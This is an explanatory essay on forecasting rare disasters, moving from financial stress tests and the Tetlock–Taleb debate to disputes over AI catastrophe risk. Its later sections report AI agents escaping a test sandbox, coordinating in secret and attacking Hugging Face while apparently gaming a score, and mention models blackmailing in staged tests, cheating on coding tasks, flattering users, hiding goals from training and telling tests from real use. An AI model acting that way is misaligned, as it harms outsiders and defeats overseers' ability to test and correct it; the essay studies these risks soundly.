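Suppose there is a 1% chance that losses exceed \$100 billion. If they do, the average loss is \$150 billion with a tail exponent of 3, \$300 billion with an exponent of 1.5 and \$1.1 trillion with an exponent of 1.1. Two forecasters who agree on the 1% chance can therefore differ sevenfold in their estimates of the average loss above that threshold.

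When the tail exponent is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Taleb and colleagues say that wars and pandemics are in this range. Financial losses can't be infinite, because wealth is finite, but their average may still depend almost entirely on a few disasters larger than any on record.

Each side also asked the other for proof of success, though neither request bears on the mathematics. Tetlock's team wanted Taleb to share the results of his strategies for profiting from crashes as openly as it shared its own results, and Taleb's team asked why people who forecast so well weren't rich.

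Taleb's side is right that a good record on likely events doesn't show that a forecaster can judge the size of a rare one. But Tetlock and his co-authors make the strong reply that anyone who prepares for extreme events has to choose which ones. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of danger are frivolous, and they limit their precautions to risks that can multiply through a whole system. Someone still has to judge which risks those are and how plausible each claim is.

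Researchers still disagree mainly about whether skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to extreme ones. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (2016) finds that, on forecasts up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise sometimes helps over long periods, but even these events are far more common than a global catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median specialist put it at 6%, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

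### Working out what would break a bank

A bank or regulator can also prepare for a bad event without estimating how likely it is. In a stress test, the bank or regulator chooses a scenario, estimates the losses on each type of asset and checks how much capital would be left.

Suppose a bank has \$1 trillion of assets and \$80 billion of capital, and must keep at least \$40 billion of capital. In a severe recession, it loses 6% on \$500 billion of mortgages and 10% on \$200 billion of business loans, or \$50 billion in total, and earns \$15 billion from the rest of its business. It ends up with \$45 billion of capital, so it passes the stress test.

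In a *reverse stress test*, a bank assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. In this example, the bank reaches its minimum when losses on mortgages rise from 6% to 7%. Passing the first test might have pleased the bank's managers, but the second shows them how little more would have to go wrong, and they can then consider whether a 7% loss is implausible. A reverse test at Silicon Valley Bank would have identified rising interest rates and uninsured depositors as possible causes of failure.

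In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, blamed *disaster myopia* for the banks' own tests having been of so little use before 2008. Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate unlikely disasters, especially those that happened long ago. British banks had to prepare for the kind of slump that comes once in 25 years. In 2007, the worst fall in output in the previous 25 years was 1.4%, but the one-in-25-year fall in records going back to 1857 was 3.8%. British output fell by more than 4% in 2009.

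The tests also treated each bank in isolation. When Haldane measured how much British banks might lose if other banks were in trouble too, the typical estimate rose by about 40%. He wanted regulators to give every bank the same scenario, work out how the banks' reactions would affect one another, and then repeat the calculation.

But better scenarios would not have been enough, because the people running the tests didn't want bad news. Before the crisis, officials had asked a group of bankers why their scenarios were so mild. One replied that nobody had any incentive to show managers a severe one, because if such a crisis happened, they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the banks anyway. Haldane says the banker turned out to be right.

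Regulators can fail at this too, even when they have no bonus to protect. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, documents such a failure in the official test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about \$5 trillion of American mortgages. From 2002 their regulator required them to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year slump. They were still passing in 2008, the year the government took them over. The Treasury eventually put about \$190 billion into the companies, which later paid it more than that in dividends.

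Frame and his co-authors found two main faults. The regulator never re-estimated its model of mortgage defaults, although lending changed a great deal in those years, and the fall in house prices in its scenario was too mild. The regulator had based the scenario on the worst regional case it could find, the slump in and around Texas in the 1980s, and assumed that the nation could do no worse. The law also set out much of the test in detail, so the companies knew years in advance what they had to pass.

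An American test in the spring of 2009 was more successful. Officials applied the same scenarios to the 19 largest banks, published each bank's results and told ten of them to raise a total of about \$75 billion in new capital. Investors became more confident in the banks, though this may have been due less to the quality of the scenarios than to the government's promise to supply any capital the banks couldn't raise themselves.

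### Acting on a range of probabilities

A stress test shows what would break a bank but not whether it is worth paying to prevent it. The regulator in the earlier example needed to know only whether the annual probability of a crisis was above 2%. More generally, if protection costs $C$ a year and would prevent a loss $L$ that has an annual probability $p$, it pays on average when

$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

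A banking rule that costs \$2 billion a year and would prevent a \$400 billion crisis is worth adopting if the probability of that crisis is above 0.5% a year. If experts disagree about whether the probability is 1% or 10%, the regulator should adopt the rule without waiting for them to agree. If the rule cost \$12 billion a year, the threshold would be 3%, and the decision would depend on which estimate is right. If it cost \$60 billion a year, the threshold would be 15%, and the regulator should reject the rule under either estimate.

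The threshold is higher if the protection is unreliable. If a rule has only a 50% chance of preventing the crisis, the threshold probability rises from 0.5% to 1%. The threshold is lower if people would pay extra to avoid a disaster, as most do when they buy insurance.

This helps settle part of the argument between Tetlock and Taleb. Taleb and his co-authors question the use of refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. It helps only someone whose threshold for acting is between those two figures, and few people will have one there. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what an American president should have done in late 2019 if his estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Many precautions have thresholds in that range, so better forecasts could have been very valuable.

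Taleb's point about the size of losses also applies to the rule. $L$ can be as uncertain as $p$, so the regulator needs a range for both. In the earlier example, losses had a 1% chance of exceeding \$100 billion. With an exponent of 3, the expected loss beyond that threshold is \$1.5 billion a year, so protection costing \$2 billion isn't worth buying. If the exponent is 1.5, the expected loss rises to \$3 billion a year and the protection is worth buying.

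### Guarding against everything

The obvious objection to this rule is that it could justify guarding against anything. Suppose a stranger says that the world's financial system will collapse, at a cost of \$100 trillion, unless you buy his software for \$1 million. The threshold is one in 100 million. You surely can't be that certain he is wrong, especially given Ord's argument about hidden mistakes. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth betting on.

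Ord and his co-authors consider a similar objection, that nobody could safely drop a pencil because nobody can prove it won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The stranger's software might likewise cause the collapse it is supposed to prevent. This reply is convincing for pencils but not for a bank with very little capital, because we know how the bank would fail and that more capital would make failure less likely.

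Another reply is that the size of a claimed disaster is no evidence for it. The stranger could just as easily have said \$100 quadrillion, which would have lowered the threshold a thousandfold. If people can invent losses freely, the probability we give their claims should fall at least as fast as the claimed losses grow, so that the rule doesn't favor whoever tells the most frightening story.

Tetlock and his co-authors raise this objection against Taleb in particular. If every worst-case story justifies precautions, anyone who can imagine a disaster can block a new technology, and preparing for every threat would soon be too expensive. A government with a limited budget has to rank precautions by how much expected loss each one prevents per dollar, which again requires rough probabilities.

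The objection to acting on tiny probabilities doesn't apply to many real risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which is about the risks of AI, dismisses it there because the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny. A regulator who prepares for a financial crisis isn't acting on a tiny probability either, since crises have begun in about 4% of years in the average rich country.

She can also look for protection that works against many causes at once. Suppose that each of five events has a 0.3% chance a year of bankrupting a country's banks, and that protection is worth buying if the chance is above 1%. A separate defence against each event would not be worth buying. But if the same extra capital would protect the banks against all five, the chance that they will need it in a given year is about 1.5%, so it is worth its cost even if nobody can say which event is the most likely. Extra capital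 would do little against a cyberattack that stopped banks making payments, so she still needs a list of the ways the system could fail.

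## The same dispute over failures of AI systems

People disagree about how likely failures of AI systems are for much the same reasons as they disagree about financial crises. The failures they have in mind range from a simultaneous outage at many banks to human extinction. No AI system has come close to killing everyone. Some people find that reassuring, while others think the record would look the same even if a disaster were coming.

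### A salesman with a perfect record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, has long warned that an AI much more capable than people would probably kill them. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), he argues against the reassuring view with a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme. A salesman points out that every investor who withdrew after two years got back 144% of the original sum. He says that anyone who expects a different result is trusting elaborate theories over observation.

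Another character replies that the salesman has a theory too. The record covers only what past investors received. To predict what the next ones will get, he has to assume that whatever produced the payments will keep producing them. A brilliant investor would have made these payments, but so would a fraudster hoping to attract more money, and nobody has seen which one runs the fund.

Bayes' rule shows how little the payments prove:

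$$\frac{P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{paid})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{paid})} = \frac{P(\text{paid}\mid\text{fraud})}{P(\text{paid}\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

Suppose a customer thinks a fund is equally likely to be honest or fraudulent. An honest fund always pays, and a young fraud has a 95% chance of paying everyone in a given year. Two years of full payment multiply the odds of fraud by $0.95^2$, or about 0.90, so the probability of fraud falls only from 50% to 47%.

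The salesman also boasts that his prediction is testable, while his opponent can't say whether the fund will collapse within two years. Yudkowsky replies that being easier to test doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. A single toss could refute someone who claims that a coin always lands heads, but no single toss can refute someone who thinks the coin is fair. Similarly, the lack of a date in a crisis warning is no reason to expect calm.

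Yudkowsky applies the argument to people who might say that AI will stay safe because it hasn't destroyed the world yet. He sketches the development of AI in stages, which he calls a vast oversimplification. Early systems are too weak to make serious plans. Later ones sometimes talk about harming people, so companies train them to stop talking that way. The next systems are capable enough to hide what they want, and the last ones act once they calculate that they would win. In this account, good behaviour before the last stage is very little evidence of how the last systems will behave, partly because training has removed the warning signs.

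The dialogue shows that a clean record can't settle the question, but not that a disaster is likely, because evidence that fits both hypotheses equally well doesn't change their odds. With the fund, Yudkowsky has a good reason to start with high odds of fraud, because steady returns of 20% a year are extremely hard to earn. He would need an equally good reason to expect hidden hostile goals in AI systems, and the dialogue doesn't contain one.

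### What a better empiricist would say

Several readers objected that any competent empiricist would look beyond the fund's own payments to what other investments earn and how often similar offers have been frauds. Suppose that nine in ten funds that advertised steady returns of 20% turned out to be fraudulent. She would then start with a 90% probability of fraud, and two years of payments would lower it only to 89%. She seems able to reject the salesman's argument from observation alone, without any theory about what the manager secretly wants.

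But she had to decide to compare the fund with other suspicious offers rather than with its own past. She couldn't decide that from the payment record; she needed some idea of why funds pay. This is the reference-class problem again, and it is much harder for AI. The danger looks small if we compare AI with earlier technologies, most of which became safer with use, and large if we compare it with the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones. Each comparison depends on a view about whether AI will remain a tool.

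Yudkowsky argues that a comparison with past cases should settle an argument only when there is just one defensible reference class and the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. Someone estimating when they will finish their holiday shopping can meet both conditions by looking at previous years. But a comparison can be useful without meeting both conditions. The red-zone indicator is informative even though it fails the first.

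Critics also complained that few people argue like the salesman. One reviewer of the dialogue looked for a sceptic who had seriously claimed that AI must be safe because it hasn't killed everyone, and found none. Another reader replied that people make the same mistake whenever they dismiss a danger only because it is "hypothetical".

Sceptics have a better reason than the clean record to distrust Yudkowsky's stages. In a 1752 essay, David Hume advised people deciding what to do in a particular case not to connect too long a chain of consequences, because some event is sure to upset the reasoning. The forecast of a dollar crash in the mid-2000s failed this way. But someone who accepts Hume's advice should be unsure about both outcomes, since "companies will notice each problem in time and fix it" is also a chain of consequences.

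### Predictions that nobody can test yet

One reader suggested *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) as a real example of the salesman's argument, but its argument is more careful than his. The essay is by three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs with AI. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods would give a superhuman AI strange goals, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

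The three founders ask for a theory that makes predictions about present AI systems that could turn out to be wrong, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as support for their theory but don't count good behaviour against it, on the grounds that companies train their models to seem friendly. The founders point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone.

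They compare this to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be trying to poison everybody, but without specific evidence the idea is absurd, because people have shared food countless times and almost never poisoned it. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than people, so the comparison is a poor guide to those systems. It is a better answer to the claim that most possible goals would be harmful, because counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training produces.

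Good behaviour in tests is stronger evidence of safety if a dangerous system would often misbehave in them. If a model with a harmful hidden goal would reveal it in 2% of tests, it would have only a 13% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so a clean record would cut the odds of such a goal to about an eighth of what they were. If the model would reveal the goal in only one test in 10,000, it would pass all 100 tests 99% of the time, and a clean record would barely change the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares could make their theory much easier to test by saying in advance which of these rates they expect, and for which systems.

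The book offers some evidence from existing models, which have blackmailed people in staged tests, cheated on programming tasks and flattered users excessively. Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of "alien drives", but Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all these things. The evidence is weak either way, because a model trained on human writing will probably express itself like a human whatever its motives. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a model with human motives could also be very dangerous if it had far more power than anyone else. That is a good reason to worry, but making this argument means giving up the book's claim that the motives would be alien.

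The main practical disagreement is about trial and error. Engineers made cars and planes safer by watching them fail and fixing the faults, and Barnett and his co-authors say that AI companies have done the same with each generation of chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this will stop working once an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, because nobody will get a second try. Barnett and his co-authors answer that power comes in degrees. They argue that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and that AI systems at a similar level would give people time to notice problems.

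Gradual growth would help, but it doesn't guarantee that problems appear early. A system can't carry out a long deception until it is capable of one, so that fault may be missing from every weaker version. Financial history also only partly supports trial and error, since runs came back among creditors whom deposit insurance didn't cover. Regulators could keep learning because the economy survived each crisis.

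### Whether extinction has a usable probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI reliably enough to inform policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider basing an estimate on past frequencies, theory or expert judgement, and reject all three.

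An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from records of many similar drivers, but there are no records of AI wiping out a species like ours. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the danger from large asteroids, because they know how asteroids move and how their number falls with size. No comparable theory exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard an expert's estimate based on neither records nor theory as a guess that only looks precise. Nobody can judge the guess by the expert's track record, because a good record on ordinary events doesn't show skill at judging very rare ones.

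They also argue on political grounds that a government that imposes burdensome rules, such as a ban on publishing the inner workings of AI models, owes people reasons they can examine. An expert's feeling that the risk is 10% isn't such a reason. This objection would be fair even if the expert happened to be right.

One reply is to break extinction into steps and estimate the probability of each, as nuclear engineers did with meltdowns. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, using his 2021 estimates. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The table also shows how the result changes with two other, illustrative sets of numbers.

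| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and act strategically is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over \$1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Humanity permanently loses control as a result | 40% | 20% | 60% |
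| This is a catastrophe for humanity's whole future | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| All six | 5% | 0.6% | 20% |

Carlsmith later raised his own total to more than 10%. Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't solve the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps fail, while Carlsmith had to use judgement at every step. Moderate changes to his six numbers move the total by a factor of more than 30.

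Some decisions would be the same anywhere in that range. Suppose that a testing rule would remove one hundredth of the risk, and that we value the loss at \$1,000 trillion, roughly nine years of world output. The totals in the table, spread over 50 years, run from about 0.012% to 0.4% a year. A rule that costs \$1 billion a year is worth having if the annual risk is above 0.01%, which is true across the whole range. A rule that costs \$100 billion a year would need a risk above 1%, which is higher than any of the estimates. At \$10 billion the threshold is 0.1%, which falls within the range, so the decision depends on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

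They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, so they might accept the cheap rule. Their argument is weaker as a case for doing nothing. A government that does not regulate AI because every estimate is unreliable is acting as if the risk were low, which no reliable estimate supports either. The assumption that the rule removes a hundredth of the risk is also a guess, and may be the hardest one to defend.

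### What forecasters expected in 2022

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, described above, is the best-known attempt to collect expert estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it and published the results in 2023. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because the tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

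In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more than the experts. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

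This is a good reason to discount superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to adopt the experts' view of extinction risk. A superforecaster could have reached 0.38% by multiplying a 50% chance of extremely capable AI by 2100 by a 0.76% chance that such an AI would kill everyone. If she became certain that it would arrive, her estimate would rise only to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the experts' figure. The institute also found that people whose forecasts had been more accurate so far didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

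A follow-up study in 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together small groups of sceptics and worried people. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. The researchers looked for an event before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that even this would close only a small part of the gap.

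### The agents that left their test

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well these agents could attack computer systems, and they were supposed to stay inside the test. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

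OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

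Until then, much of the discussion of agents escaping from tests and working together against outsiders had been theoretical. The incident is a precedent for both, and for a developer taking a week to recognise its own system's work. The number of agents involved also suggests that they did not act independently. If each of the 1,200 had a separate 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. Agents that share a design and can talk to one another may fail together, much as mortgages did in a national housing slump, so a risk estimate that treats them as independent could be far too low.

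The incident also supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI had told the agents to attack computers, so the failure was that they did it in the wrong place. They were apparently trying to understand a score, which resembles a fault researchers have known about for decades. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal went round in circles instead, because it earned a reward for approaching the goal and received no penalty for riding away. Barnett and colleagues had listed this kind of behaviour, called *reward hacking*, among the most plausible risks. The incident therefore fits their expectation of familiar faults at least as well as it fits an explanation based on hidden hostile goals. It also shows that familiar faults can harm outsiders on a large scale.

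Sceptics and worried people could both learn from such an incident and still disagree. Suppose both groups think an incident like this by 2026 was three times as likely if AI is on course for a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who initially put the chance of catastrophe at 1% should then raise it to about 3%, and someone who put it at 20% should raise it to about 43%.

Treating the incident as a near miss gives an equally uncertain answer. If two such incidents happen each year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the annual risk is 0.02%. If the chance is 1 in 100, the risk is 2%. To choose between these figures, an investigator would need to know what limited the damage. It might have been Hugging Face's defences, the agents' lack of ability, or their limited goals. Having more capable agents would remove only the protection that came from lack of ability, though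 it might also weaken the defences.

So there is now some precedent for large failures of AI agents, but still none for an AI system that people couldn't eventually stop.

### AI as a threat to banks

Financial regulators worry about a less extreme failure, in which AI disrupts many banks at once. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to finance ministers and central bankers worldwide about the most advanced AI models. According to The Week's *The AI bubble and warnings of doom*, he warned that cyber-disruption could spread between countries through a highly interconnected financial system. He also said that many countries had no procedures for managing the development and release of such models. He identified a weakness but didn't estimate how likely such a disruption was.

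The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors the financial system, had explained the mechanism in more detail a month earlier in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It says that the models can find large numbers of security flaws, many of them serious, although data on their use in the real world are limited. Banks need time to fix a flaw without interrupting their services, and they may have less time if attackers use such models. The number of flaws could also overwhelm the people who fix them. If a bank can fix 100 flaws a month and the number found each month rises from 90 to 150, its backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 600 after a year.

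Bentzien's *Vujcic* reports a speech on 16 November in which Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, said that AI could favour attackers, at least in the short run, because financial firms may face higher costs and tighter constraints when they use it for defence. He said the bank's concerns about AI had been mostly about share prices a year earlier, but now also included debt, the rapid adoption of AI and cyberattacks.

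The ECB's own study of the subject, Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), came out the same day. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports its findings on major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026. Malicious acts caused relatively few of them, and most of those few did little damage. About one-fifth began at companies that supply the banks, mainly with computer systems. Income Magazine's *BCE*, a Romanian report on the same study, puts that share at about one-third, so the exact figure is uncertain.

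These numbers are mildly reassuring about the recent past, but they are a poor basis for estimating future attacks if AI changes what attackers can do. They also show that a bank can suffer a serious outage without any attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from a single supplier, the security company CrowdStrike, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, which disrupted banks and grounded thousands of flights.

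Weistroffer's ECB study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), raises the same concern about suppliers of AI. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study argues that banks can be exposed to the same failure even if they use AI for different tasks. One bank might use a model to assess borrowers while another uses the same model to detect fraud, and both would be disrupted if the model's provider failed. About 20% of EU companies used at least one kind of AI in 2025, up from about 13.5% the year before. The study calls for better data on how firms use AI and closer supervision of critical providers.

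Moving away from large providers wouldn't necessarily make banks safer. A bank that left one might share fewer outages with its rivals but have more outages of its own. According to CNA, the ECB thinks that large providers can improve banks' defences because they often have early access to the most capable models and know how to use them. Vesti.bg's *ЕЦБ предупреди за опасни кибератаки с ИИ* adds that the ECB considers cybersecurity at euro-area banks generally strong but finds that the banks have unequal access to the newest models.

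The ECB says euro-area banks have plenty of capital and cash-like assets, though these wouldn't restart a payment system. An outage would turn into a financial crisis only if it led to runs or widespread bank failures. That could happen if customers couldn't get to their money for several days and stopped trusting solvent banks. The ECB advises banks to tell customers to keep enough cash at home, which addresses part of this problem.

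In November 2026, reports also attributed outages at banks and airlines to AI. This can mean that criminals used AI to break in, that an employee used it to write faulty code, that an AI agent took a harmful action itself, or that a company supplying AI had a breakdown. Each would be evidence about a different danger. Until an investigation establishes which of these happened, a forecaster should count the episodes as outages, not as failures of AI.

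### Where the comparison with finance fails

Economists can test their ideas about credit booms against two centuries of crises. But people have used AI agents widely for only a few years, which is too short a record to rule out much. The calculation that gave a ceiling of 5% a year after 60 quiet years gives a ceiling of about 63% a year after three.

The record of AI failures also goes out of date faster than the record of bank panics. Old panics can help explain new ones because banks still depend on short-term debt. But AI developers release more capable models every few months, and a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had. A good safety record for last year's model is therefore weaker evidence about this year's model than a bank's past record is about its future.

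Unlike a financial crisis, human extinction would leave nobody to count it, so the number of past cases is zero however great the danger. Forecasters estimating the risk of extinction must therefore rely on smaller failures and on an understanding of causes, which are harder to inspect than in finance. An analyst can read in a bank's accounts how much it owes and how soon its lenders can demand payment, but researchers have no reliable way to read an AI model's goals from the billions of numbers that make it up.

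AI is easier to study in one respect, because a developer can run the same model thousands of times in a simulated company, whereas economists can't rerun 2006 with different interest rates. If the model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. This works only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. Banks have similarly exploited knowing when they would have to report. In 2008 Lehman Brothers used a special form of repo to move about \$50 billion off its balance sheet just before the dates when it reported its debts. A supervisor can get around that by checking the accounts on a day the bank doesn't expect, but an AI developer has to build a test that the model can't distinguish from real work, which becomes harder as models become more capable.
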